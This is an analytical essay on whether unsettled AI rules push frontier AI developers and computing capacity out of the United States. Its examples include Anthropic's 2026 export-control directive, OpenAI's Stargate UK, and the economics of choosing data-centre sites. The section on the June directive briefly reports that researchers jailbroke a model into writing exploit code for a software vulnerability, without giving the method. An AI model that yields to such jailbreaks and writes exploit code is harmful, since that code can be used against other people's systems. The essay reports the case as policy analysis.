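This dispute was about procurement, not a safety rule. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the use of its models than the government did, so lighter regulation would not have resolved it. The case does show how uncertain the treatment of a single company can be. Anthropic could not have predicted from American AI law that a disagreement over contract terms could threaten its sales to every military contractor.

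Britain saw an opportunity to attract more of Anthropic's business. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Civil servants drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing of the company's shares in London and the United States. They planned to present these to Amodei when he visited in late May, according to Shah (2026) in *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says*.

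In mid-April, before the visit, Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, about four times its staff there. The timing suggests that the government's proposals were not the deciding factor, because a company seldom arranges an office of that size in a few weeks. Anthropic was expanding in Europe before the dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported the previous December that the company wanted about 25,000 square feet in Dublin.

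OpenAI provides a rough comparison. It had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation, so it had no such reason to leave. Yet Shehadi reports in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that OpenAI signalled it would more than double its British workforce in the same week as Anthropic's announcement. Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Shehadi that the dispute might have sped up Anthropic's expansion, which could be a political signal to Washington. But she thought Britain's skilled workforce and tax rates could have brought the office there within a few years anyway. The London office would count as diversion only if the new jobs would otherwise have gone to the United States, and the evidence suggests it is more likely that the growth was coming anyway.

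### The June directive

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

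The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, since any model can probably be jailbroken to some degree.

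Anthropic then switched the models off for all customers, Americans included, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes clear. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice. Some reports, including The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), wrongly state that the shutdown applied only to users outside the United States. The worldwide shutdown gave no country an advantage, whereas a cutoff only for foreigners would have given businesses that depend on the models a reason to be in the United States.

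The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers.

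According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic went further than earlier practice in three ways:

- The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an abandoned Biden-era rule had covered only the model's weights.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.
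- It required a licence for every foreigner in the world, although the regulation it cited concerns particular countries.

A company reading the published rules on June 11 would therefore have concluded that it needed no licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government did not publish the order or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it within weeks.

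The directive combined features of a safety rule and an export control. Like a safety rule, it was meant to prevent serious harm from an AI model, but it set no standard that other developers could meet in advance. It also increased both the expected cost of the government's policy and uncertainty about that policy, so a developer's reaction could not have shown which mattered more.

### How the government lifted it

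On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations and their foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department ended the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable was available again the next day.

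Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside compute for government research. The dispute therefore left the company more closely tied to the US government than before.

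Moving staff abroad would not have protected Anthropic from the directive, because British researchers in its new London office would have lost access to the company's models. European servers would not have helped either, since running the models for European customers would still have counted as an export. To escape the directive, Anthropic would have had to stop being an American company and then train a new model elsewhere, which would have taken far longer than 18 days. If a government is likely to lift a restriction soon, a company does better to negotiate and wait, much as Bernanke's theory of investment would predict.

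The directive could still influence later decisions. A foreign researcher choosing between jobs in San Francisco and Paris now has to consider that the American job could suddenly come with limits on what they may work on. Foreign customers have a reason to keep a non-American supplier in reserve. Export controls can therefore keep existing companies where they are while encouraging competitors elsewhere.

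### Austria's proposal and the American listing

On June 28 Austria's government published a letter to the European Commission from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation. He proposed that the EU look for a way to host Anthropic and offer it investment, access to European customers and legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He did not say whether he meant a headquarters, a subsidiary or a European stake in the company. He admitted people would doubt it could be done.

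The Commission focused on European users' access to the models. Its spokesman said such security measures should not discriminate against partners, as Foo and Bayer reported for Reuters, and its officials held talks with Washington about restoring the service. A European Parliament committee that questioned Anthropic in July had invited the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent a member of its technical staff instead. The employee said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a lasting framework, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. One MEP complained that the company "doesn't care about Europe".

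Anthropic went public in the United States in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The planned listing had given it a strong reason to end its dispute with the government because, as Bove points out, investors would have worried about a government that could switch off the company's models whenever it liked. But the dispute had not stopped the company's growth. City AM put its value at $380 billion in early April, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Even a loss of several billion dollars in sales was small compared with what Anthropic could gain by staying close to American customers, investors and compute.

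| Event in 2026 | Kind of measure | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | Procurement dispute | Nothing |
| London office for 800, April | None; Britain was courting the company | Possibly diversion, more likely planned growth |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control with a safety purpose | Nothing; Anthropic withdrew two products for 18 days |
| Austrian proposal, June | None | Nothing so far |
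| Stock-market listing, November | None | Nothing; Anthropic raised its capital in the United States |

It is too early to rule out a slower response, because a developer that decided in June to put its next large team in Europe might not have hired anyone yet. The year's events also don't show how developers would respond to a strict but predictable safety rule, because neither measure against Anthropic was one.

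### Asking for rules instead of leaving

According to Constantin, the executives who told Politico that the improvised regime was worse than Biden's plans asked for a formal framework. They did not threaten to go abroad. Their complaint extended beyond Anthropic. In late June the administration pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI agreed but called this a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process.

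Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of voluntary frameworks and company-specific interventions with few published standards. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that developers also had to negotiate with several government agencies that sometimes disagreed. In August, officials told a few companies that the framework for voluntary reviews of new models would not be published. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) quoted a complaint that this amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

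These complaints are better evidence of uncertainty than most, because the executives were asking to be regulated. A company that only wanted lower costs would have asked the government to leave it alone. Anthropic went further and supported a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts. But asking for a law doesn't prove that a company would accept a strict one, since formal rules could cost companies less than the treatment they were getting, and large developers may expect to help write them.

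In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), Senate Democrats blamed the administration's lack of clarity for American companies' growing use of Chinese AI models. Even if they are right, this is a shift by customers, not developers. The Chinese models were also cheaper, which could explain the switch by itself.

### Threats and what followed

Companies have threatened to leave over much milder measures than the June directive. OpenAI provides the clearest record.

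| Warning | Rule in question | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating there if it could not | Broad AI law, including safety rules | Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened several EU offices |
| August 2024: OpenAI wrote that California's SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state | Safety rule | The governor vetoed the bill |
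| 2025: OpenAI raised the risk of "regulatory arbitrage" in its submission on British copyright law | Copyright rule | In 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data centre, citing energy costs as well as copyright, but planned to expand its British staff |
| September 2025: The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked its corporate restructuring | Law on charities | OpenAI denied planning to leave. The state allowed a revised restructuring, and OpenAI promised to stay |

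These warnings were about different kinds of departure. OpenAI was already headquartered in California in 2023, so Altman was talking about withdrawing a service from Europe. The 2024 letter predicted what other people would do. Only the 2025 discussions were about moving the company itself, and they had nothing to do with AI safety.

SB 1047 never took effect, so the threat that engineers would leave California was never tested. Bloomberg reported at the time that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty in California, but the company leased another large building in the city within months. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based, so moving to Texas would not have been enough to avoid it.

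California later passed SB 53, and OpenAI stayed and asked the state to extend the law. SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, so this doesn't refute the 2024 warning, but it does show that a developer's opposition to a bill doesn't reliably predict whether the developer will leave once a related law passes.

### How to test a threat

Research on climate policy offers a better way to judge relocation threats than taking companies at their word. European manufacturers warned that the EU's carbon permits would force them to move abroad. The EU responded by giving free permits to industries that emitted a lot of carbon or faced strong foreign competition. *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014) examined whether those permits went to the companies most likely to leave.

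Their team called managers at 761 manufacturing companies in six European countries. Interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would lead the company to move production abroad or close the site, and scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no effect, 3 meant a loss of at least a tenth of production, and 5 meant complete closure or relocation. The average score was below 2. The interviewers then asked how the answer would change if the company received free permits for 80% of its emissions.

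The second question is more useful, because compensation should go where it changes decisions. Suppose two factories each employ 1,000 people, and the same payment would reduce the first factory's chance of leaving from 5% to 4% and the second's from 40% to 10%. The payment would save an average of 10 jobs at the first factory and 300 at the second. Martin and colleagues found that the EU had greatly overcompensated industry for the risk it faced. By giving the permits to the companies whose decisions they would change most, the EU could have reduced the overall risk of job losses by more than half at no extra cost.

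Interviews cannot show what companies eventually did. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tracked the emissions of 1,122 multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the carbon market had pushed emissions out of Europe. Permits were cheap for much of that time and many companies got them free, so a stricter policy might have had a different result.

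Researchers could question AI developers in a similar way by asking the people who choose sites, in confidence, what share of a planned team or data centre would go elsewhere under a given rule. They could then ask how the answer would change if the rule stayed equally strict but the government guaranteed it for ten years. The larger the change, the more the decision would seem to depend on uncertainty rather than strictness. The method would be weaker for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their managers would know that their answers could influence policy, whereas each of the 761 manufacturers had little reason to think so.

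### Could Washington stop a developer from leaving?

AI developers' threats to leave the United States would carry little weight if the government could stop them from leaving. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that the government could and probably would, even if a company tried to move to an allied country.

The argument is that a company seeking independence from the US government would have to move its chips, staff, money and models, because the government could still reach a company that kept its chips in Virginia or its money in New York. The president can restrict chip exports without a new law, including a company's shipments of its own chips abroad. Smuggling the chips out would be difficult, because smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions, with hundreds or thousands of staff knowing about the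 plan.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block transactions involving foreigners during a declared emergency. That could stop the company from transferring cash, buildings or model weights to a new foreign parent. Violating either set of controls is a crime.

Redwood Research thinks a company that abandoned its American assets and started again would lose its place at the frontier unless it was very far ahead. It would lose its models and most of its compute, because the big American cloud companies have built almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The American government could press chipmakers not to supply it by threatening their access to American equipment and software. International banks would avoid it for fear of losing their American business, so it might struggle even to pay salaries.

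The June directive supports part of this argument. The government acted in one afternoon, without Congress, and relied on a broader reading of its export powers than Redwood Research's case requires. Blocking a shipment of chips would be a much more ordinary use of those powers than preventing a Canadian from using Claude.

Courts might limit what the government could do. Redwood Research notes that the ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned taxes, whereas blocking a transaction is what the emergency law was written for. But the law exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 orders against the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers model weights, though no court has settled the question. Even a developer with a good case might win too late. Anthropic waited nearly six months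 for its August victory over the Pentagon, and some frontier models are surpassed sooner than that.

Allied governments could offer a company protection, money and a new market. The Decoder notes that American developers count on European revenue to pay for training, which gives Europe some leverage. The only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines is also in the Netherlands. But after the June directive, European officials asked Washington to restore access to Anthropic's models and did not retaliate. Sheltering a company the United States was trying to stop would bring a much bigger confrontation.

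Gradual diversion is harder to prevent than a sudden departure. A developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco while placing each new team and data centre abroad, until most of its work took place there. Redwood Research expects the government to object to this too, and it might, since the administration is reportedly interested in banning American AI data centres overseas. But the Trump administration also dropped a Biden administration rule that required some companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, and it has allowed chip sales to China and large data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research replies that American chipmakers profit from those sales, whereas nobody in the United States would profit from losing a frontier developer. This reply is weaker for gradual diversion, because a developer that builds abroad still buys American chips and earns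 money for American shareholders.

Researchers can also leave on their own. Redwood Research accepts this but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to catch up without the models, money and chips. One example is the French developer Mistral, whose three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. It has bought large numbers of American chips without objection from Washington, but its models have remained behind the leading American ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also based his new company in Paris. Neither case involved fleeing American rules. Mistral's founders were already working in Europe, LeCun left Meta after disagreeing with the industry's approach to research, and both chose a place with more demanding AI laws than the United States.

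The argument is therefore strong in the case of a frontier developer that tries to leave all at once and against the government's wishes. It is weaker for one that gradually diverts work abroad. It does not apply to moves within the United States, because no export control would stop a company from leaving California for Texas, as Elon Musk did with the headquarters of Tesla and SpaceX. Without moving, a developer can also threaten to withhold a product from a country, as Altman did in 2023.

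### A company that did move

Manus, a start-up founded in China, did move to another country, but it isn't a frontier developer. Its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website, ran on other companies' models, including Claude. Moving was easier because Manus had no large training data centres to leave behind.

In the spring of 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. The US Treasury then asked whether the deal broke new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. By that summer Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, transferred about 40 of its core technical staff there and dismissed most of its other staff in China. American restrictions on Chinese companies explain the move better than Chinese safety rules do. The company needed American investors and models, and both were easier to get from Singapore.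 Officials had not decided whether Manus counted as Chinese, which created some uncertainty, but a clear ban on investing in it would have been an even stronger reason to leave.

The move seemed to have worked when Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry then announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The next month China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it.

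China did not stop Manus from moving its headquarters, but it could still act against the founders and block the sale that made the move profitable. It did both, even though Manus had only a few dozen engineers in Singapore and no frontier model of its own. The United States would have more reason and more means to act against a company the size of Anthropic, whose chips, banks and investors are mostly American.

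## What decides where AI computing capacity is built?

If uncertainty about safety rules were diverting frontier AI development, the effect would probably appear first in the location of new computing capacity, because each data centre requires a choice of site. So far, most new capacity has gone to the United States, where future rules are among the hardest to predict.

### Where the chips are and who controls them

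Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

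The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). All the large AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

China's share is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

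Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya counts as Kenyan compute by location and American compute by ownership.

The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. Google DeepMind runs mostly on its parent company's chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly rented theirs, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that both want to invest in their own. The company that picks a site may therefore be a cloud provider or a data center builder, while the safety rules apply to the developer that rents the chips. A rule can affect the choice of site only if the developer cares enough about it to ask for a different location or to pay less for the one offered.

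### What a late start costs

Phillips-Robins and his colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. (The largest sites now planned will draw several thousand megawatts.) In the United States, such a data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one condition at a time.

| Change to an American data centre | Value lost ($ million) |
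|---|---|
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Faster tax write-offs for equipment end | 61 |

Delay matters most because the data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Local costs matter less because chips and other computing equipment, which cost roughly the same everywhere, make up about 80% of the initial spending, by a Bank of America estimate. Electricity in the United States costs less than a tenth of annual revenue.

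The time from project approval to first operation differs widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the difference comes from connecting to the electricity grid, which can take up to seven years in northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. American developers often avoid this wait by generating their own power from gas turbines, which can save a year or more. Power from turbines costs more than grid power, and one large manufacturer has sold all the turbines it can make until 2029.

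The UAE comes first in the model's ranking, the United States second and Germany last. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Large subsidies can also matter. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible data centre more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. Customers matter more than any of these factors, since a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to the data centre's value, compared with the UAE's 3.5% advantage over the United States.

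The model depends on many debatable assumptions, and much of the relevant information is private. It also measures time only from when a project has its main permits, so it leaves out most of the time companies spend getting planning permission. The ranking of the factors is more reliable than the dollar figures.

A shortage of chips could make power less decisive. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, describes chip production as a binding limit on the growth of AI compute this year, whereas Microsoft's chief executive has said that his company's biggest problem was power. They can both be right, because the supply of chips limits how much capacity the world can build, while the supply of power helps determine which country gets it. When chips are scarce, those meant for a site that is running late will probably go to another site.

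### Where would a safety rule rank?

The Carnegie model does not include AI safety rules, but we can use it to estimate how much a rule would have to cost to matter as much as a year's delay. If losing revenue hurts a data centre as much as gaining it helps, the answer is 3.2% of revenue. That is about $75 million a year for one 100-megawatt data centre, or about $1.5 billion a year for a developer using twenty of them. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents would probably cost a developer far less. But leaving the chips idle for twelve days a year would lose about the same share of revenue. A rule that stopped releases at short notice could therefore matter much more than one that required paperwork, unless the developer could use the chips for something else.

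Waiting for a government to settle its rules is also expensive, because it delays construction. Suppose a company expects to learn the rules in a year and thinks there is a 10% chance they will be strict. By Bernanke's rule, leaving discounting aside, it should wait only if strict rules would cost it more than $5.4 billion, which is ten times the cost of the delay and over half the value of the data centre.

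### Why training can be far from users

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections inside the data centre. They do not need to be near customers, because training takes weeks or months and the developer can then copy the finished model to any other data centre. The developer can therefore train at any single site with enough power.

When a customer uses a finished model, distance from the data centre adds to the wait for a reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between London and a data centre in Virginia takes about 60 milliseconds. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot to write a page will not notice that delay, but it might make a factory robot too slow to react to a falling box. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider distance unimportant for most uses of AI today but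 expect it to matter more as robots, driverless cars and live translation spread.

Laws can also require a service to be close to its customers. Many countries insist that some kinds of data stay within their borders, so a hospital or ministry may have to use a local data centre even if power is expensive there.

Whether a safety rule can influence the choice of site depends on what triggers it. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a jurisdiction, wherever the product was made, while a location rule applies only to activity inside the jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 most resemble market-access rules, which a developer cannot avoid by moving a training run to another country. A location rule on training would be much easier to avoid, because training is the easiest part of the work to move.

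### Stargate UK

OpenAI's British data centre project is the case people most often cite as an AI investment lost to regulation. The company announced it in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre builder. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning that it would consider renting them, and said it might later expand to 31,000. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips by that December.

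OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. The regulation was about copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Britain had not settled whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and experts cited in Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* pointed to that uncertainty. Regulatory uncertainty may therefore partly explain the pause, but it was not uncertainty about a safety rule.

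Copyright is also a weak explanation for the timing. The law was already unsettled when OpenAI announced the project, and it mainly affects training. OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as part of a programme to help governments build their own AI capacity, which suggests that it was meant to run finished models for British customers. Energy costs are a better explanation. British industrial electricity was already expensive in 2025, but prices had risen since. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity does about as much harm as the ten extra months it takes to open a data centre in Britain rather than the United States.

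OpenAI was also cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). A company in that position would look first at projects it could drop cheaply, and Stargate UK was one. The planned date for the first chips had passed without any construction at the main site, and OpenAI and Nscale were still negotiating terms, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers*. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited that site before announcing the project, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026).

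Another American company's withdrawal from a UK project supports the view that electricity was a bigger obstacle than AI law. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a separate Nscale data centre in Essex, where it would have been the main tenant, DCD reports. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the decision to the wait for power. According to Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay because UK's 'largest AI supercomputer'*, Nscale faces years of delay there because the grid cannot supply enough power.

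Stargate UK was still paused in July 2026, and its builder's troubles in Essex make an early restart less likely. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI needed to save money and gave up an expensive location where it had committed almost nothing. Copyright may have made the decision easier. But even if Britain had settled its copyright law in OpenAI's favour in March, the company would still have had a reason to cut spending, and it would have had no building or final contract with Nscale.

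### A cap that never took effect

The US government came close to deciding by regulation where much of the world's AI compute would be built. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. The rule set no limit for the United States and 18 allies, and allowed almost no chips to go to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap that came to about 50,000 H100s over three years, as Rhodium Group explains in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Large American cloud companies could get permission to exceed the cap, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one capped country.

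The AI Diffusion Framework was an export control, though it also restricted the spread of model weights for security reasons. Analysts expected it to divert investment. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, SemiAnalysis predicted trouble for planned data centres in India, Brazil, the Middle East and Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It did not expect total chip sales to fall much, because companies would build in exempt countries or let American cloud companies take over the projects. Malaysia had a lot to lose, since it was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

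The rule gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Until then, companies had known for four months what the caps would be but not whether they would take effect. Companies had reason to wait if they expected Trump to drop the rule, or to import chips before the caps began if they expected him to keep it.

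Malaysia hedged between China and the United States. A plan emerged to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei in a national AI project. By July the government was helping American officials investigate chip smuggling and had begun requiring permits for advanced American chips, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. Fulcrum's *Saving Malaysia's AI Dream Amid Shifting US Tech and Trade Policies* recommended a similar mix of finding other suppliers and reassuring Washington.

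It is unclear whether the uncertainty delayed or moved any particular data centre. Four months is short compared with the two or three years a project takes, and a company could use the time to prepare its site. American policy also remained unpredictable after the rule was withdrawn. The withdrawal removed a known cap and left host countries to negotiate for chips with an administration that had promised a replacement without describing it. Uncertainty may therefore have risen even though the expected rules became less strict.

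Later events suggest that the rule would have changed less than its supporters and critics expected. Without it, cloud companies did not have to keep half of their compute in the United States, yet the American share of new compute rose to 78%. The caps might still have mattered a great deal to Malaysia or the UAE, whose plans are large for countries of their size but small compared with America's.

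### Strict rules that did move compute

American export controls have already changed where Chinese companies use chips. The controls limit which chips a company can bring into China, but have generally allowed a Chinese company to rent the same chips abroad while its staff and headquarters stay in China. Compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the user of an AI chip can be anywhere, so a company can build a data centre in Malaysia and use it remotely.

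Some of the chips may not stay in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, studied Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz considers smuggling a plausible reason for the gap in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

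The details of the export controls have changed often, but their main aim has been clear since 2022, so their strictness explains the move abroad better than uncertainty does. A Chinese developer that needs the best chips has to use them abroad even if it is certain the rules will never change. The controls are also very strong location rules because they can deny a developer the equipment altogether, and no safety rule now in force does anything similar.

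Local limits on data centres have moved projects too. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of their land and electricity use, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Many developers built in Johor instead, a short drive from their customers, where land and power were also cheaper. Some developers in Germany are reportedly turning to Belgium because of the queue for grid connections.

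If one US state is unwelcoming, developers can usually build in another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of the country's speed in building data centres to this freedom, and warn that it may not last. Legislators in Georgia, Oklahoma and Virginia have proposed blocking new data centres. DCD reported in October 2026 that a Virginia bill would halt them statewide for three years. These proposals create uncertainty for anyone planning a site, but they are mostly about electricity bills, land and jobs rather than AI safety.

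Building is much quicker in Texas than in California, and faster permits and power connections are enough to explain why developers choose Texas. California also has the stricter AI safety law, SB 53, but training in Texas does not exempt a developer from it, so the choice does not by itself show that developers are avoiding the law.

### The Gulf

Projects in the Persian Gulf help show whether developers are drawn by power, capital or lighter rules. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, and Saudi Arabia has its own plans. The Emirati and Saudi governments both have money to invest, can approve projects quickly and have no law like the EU's AI Act.

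Capital alone cannot explain where data centres are built, because Gulf investors also fund them outside the region. MGX, an Emirati investment fund, is backing a joint project in France worth more than $30 billion. France applies the AI Act, so European safety rules evidently did not deter the fund's managers.

An American developer would gain little from lighter safety rules in Abu Dhabi, because it would still have to meet market-access rules elsewhere if it trained its models there. American companies also need their government's permission to send the best chips to the Gulf, and the chips come with conditions. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the US government could use its partnerships in the Gulf to spread requirements for security, transparency and accountability.

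Quick access to electricity is the most convincing explanation for where AI computing capacity is built. The UAE's government can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI data centres first, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Lighter planning and electricity rules do help the Gulf, but a democracy could copy some of that speed without changing its AI safety law.

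The war with Iran put this advantage at risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In the Carnegie model, a short war that delayed construction by six months would make a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. A long war would make it worth 7.8% less and drop the UAE from first place to sixth. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract attacks from countries that want to hurt a rival. The region's AI rules were the same before and after the strikes, so its attractiveness can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI regulation.

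The Gulf also has too little electricity to replace the United States as a site for AI computing. Its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. The region can host some very large projects, but not most of the world's AI compute.

### What is left for safety rules to explain

Safety rules explain little about where AI compute is now located. The United States had most of the world's AI compute before any American state passed a frontier safety law, and its share of new compute has grown since California's took effect. This is weak evidence that developers welcome such laws, because they might have built more without them. It is stronger evidence against the claim that unsettled rules are already driving compute out of the country, since the first half of 2026 included both the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June directive.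 But data centres that opened in those months resulted from earlier decisions, so any reaction to the events of 2026 may not appear until 2028.

Europe's small share is harder to interpret because companies knew for years that the AI Act was coming, and some may have decided against building there before its duties applied. But the Act is the same in Finland, which the Carnegie model ranks near the top, and in Germany, which it ranks last. Their rankings show that power and construction times differ enough within one legal system to make one site good and another bad. They cannot prove that the Act has no effect, because the model leaves out safety rules.

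Safety rules could matter more in future, because the differences between the leading countries are small. The UAE's lead over the United States is worth about 2% of a data centre's revenue. A location rule that cost more than that, such as a limit on the size of training runs inside a country or legal authority to shut down its data centres, could change which country came first. Training sites would be more exposed, because they can be almost anywhere with enough power. Even then, a developer would have to find power elsewhere, and waiting for it could easily cost more than the rule.

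## Would relocation weaken oversight of frontier AI?

When a frontier developer moves abroad, oversight weakens only if its old government loses authority over the company and its new one oversees it less. Suppose a company moved from San Francisco to Paris and kept selling its models in both places. It would have the same duties under EU law for those models as before, and California could still regulate what it sold to Californians. Those duties would remain even if the company moved to a country with no safety law. The move would mainly affect what the old government could control only because the company was on its territory.

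### What a government can still reach

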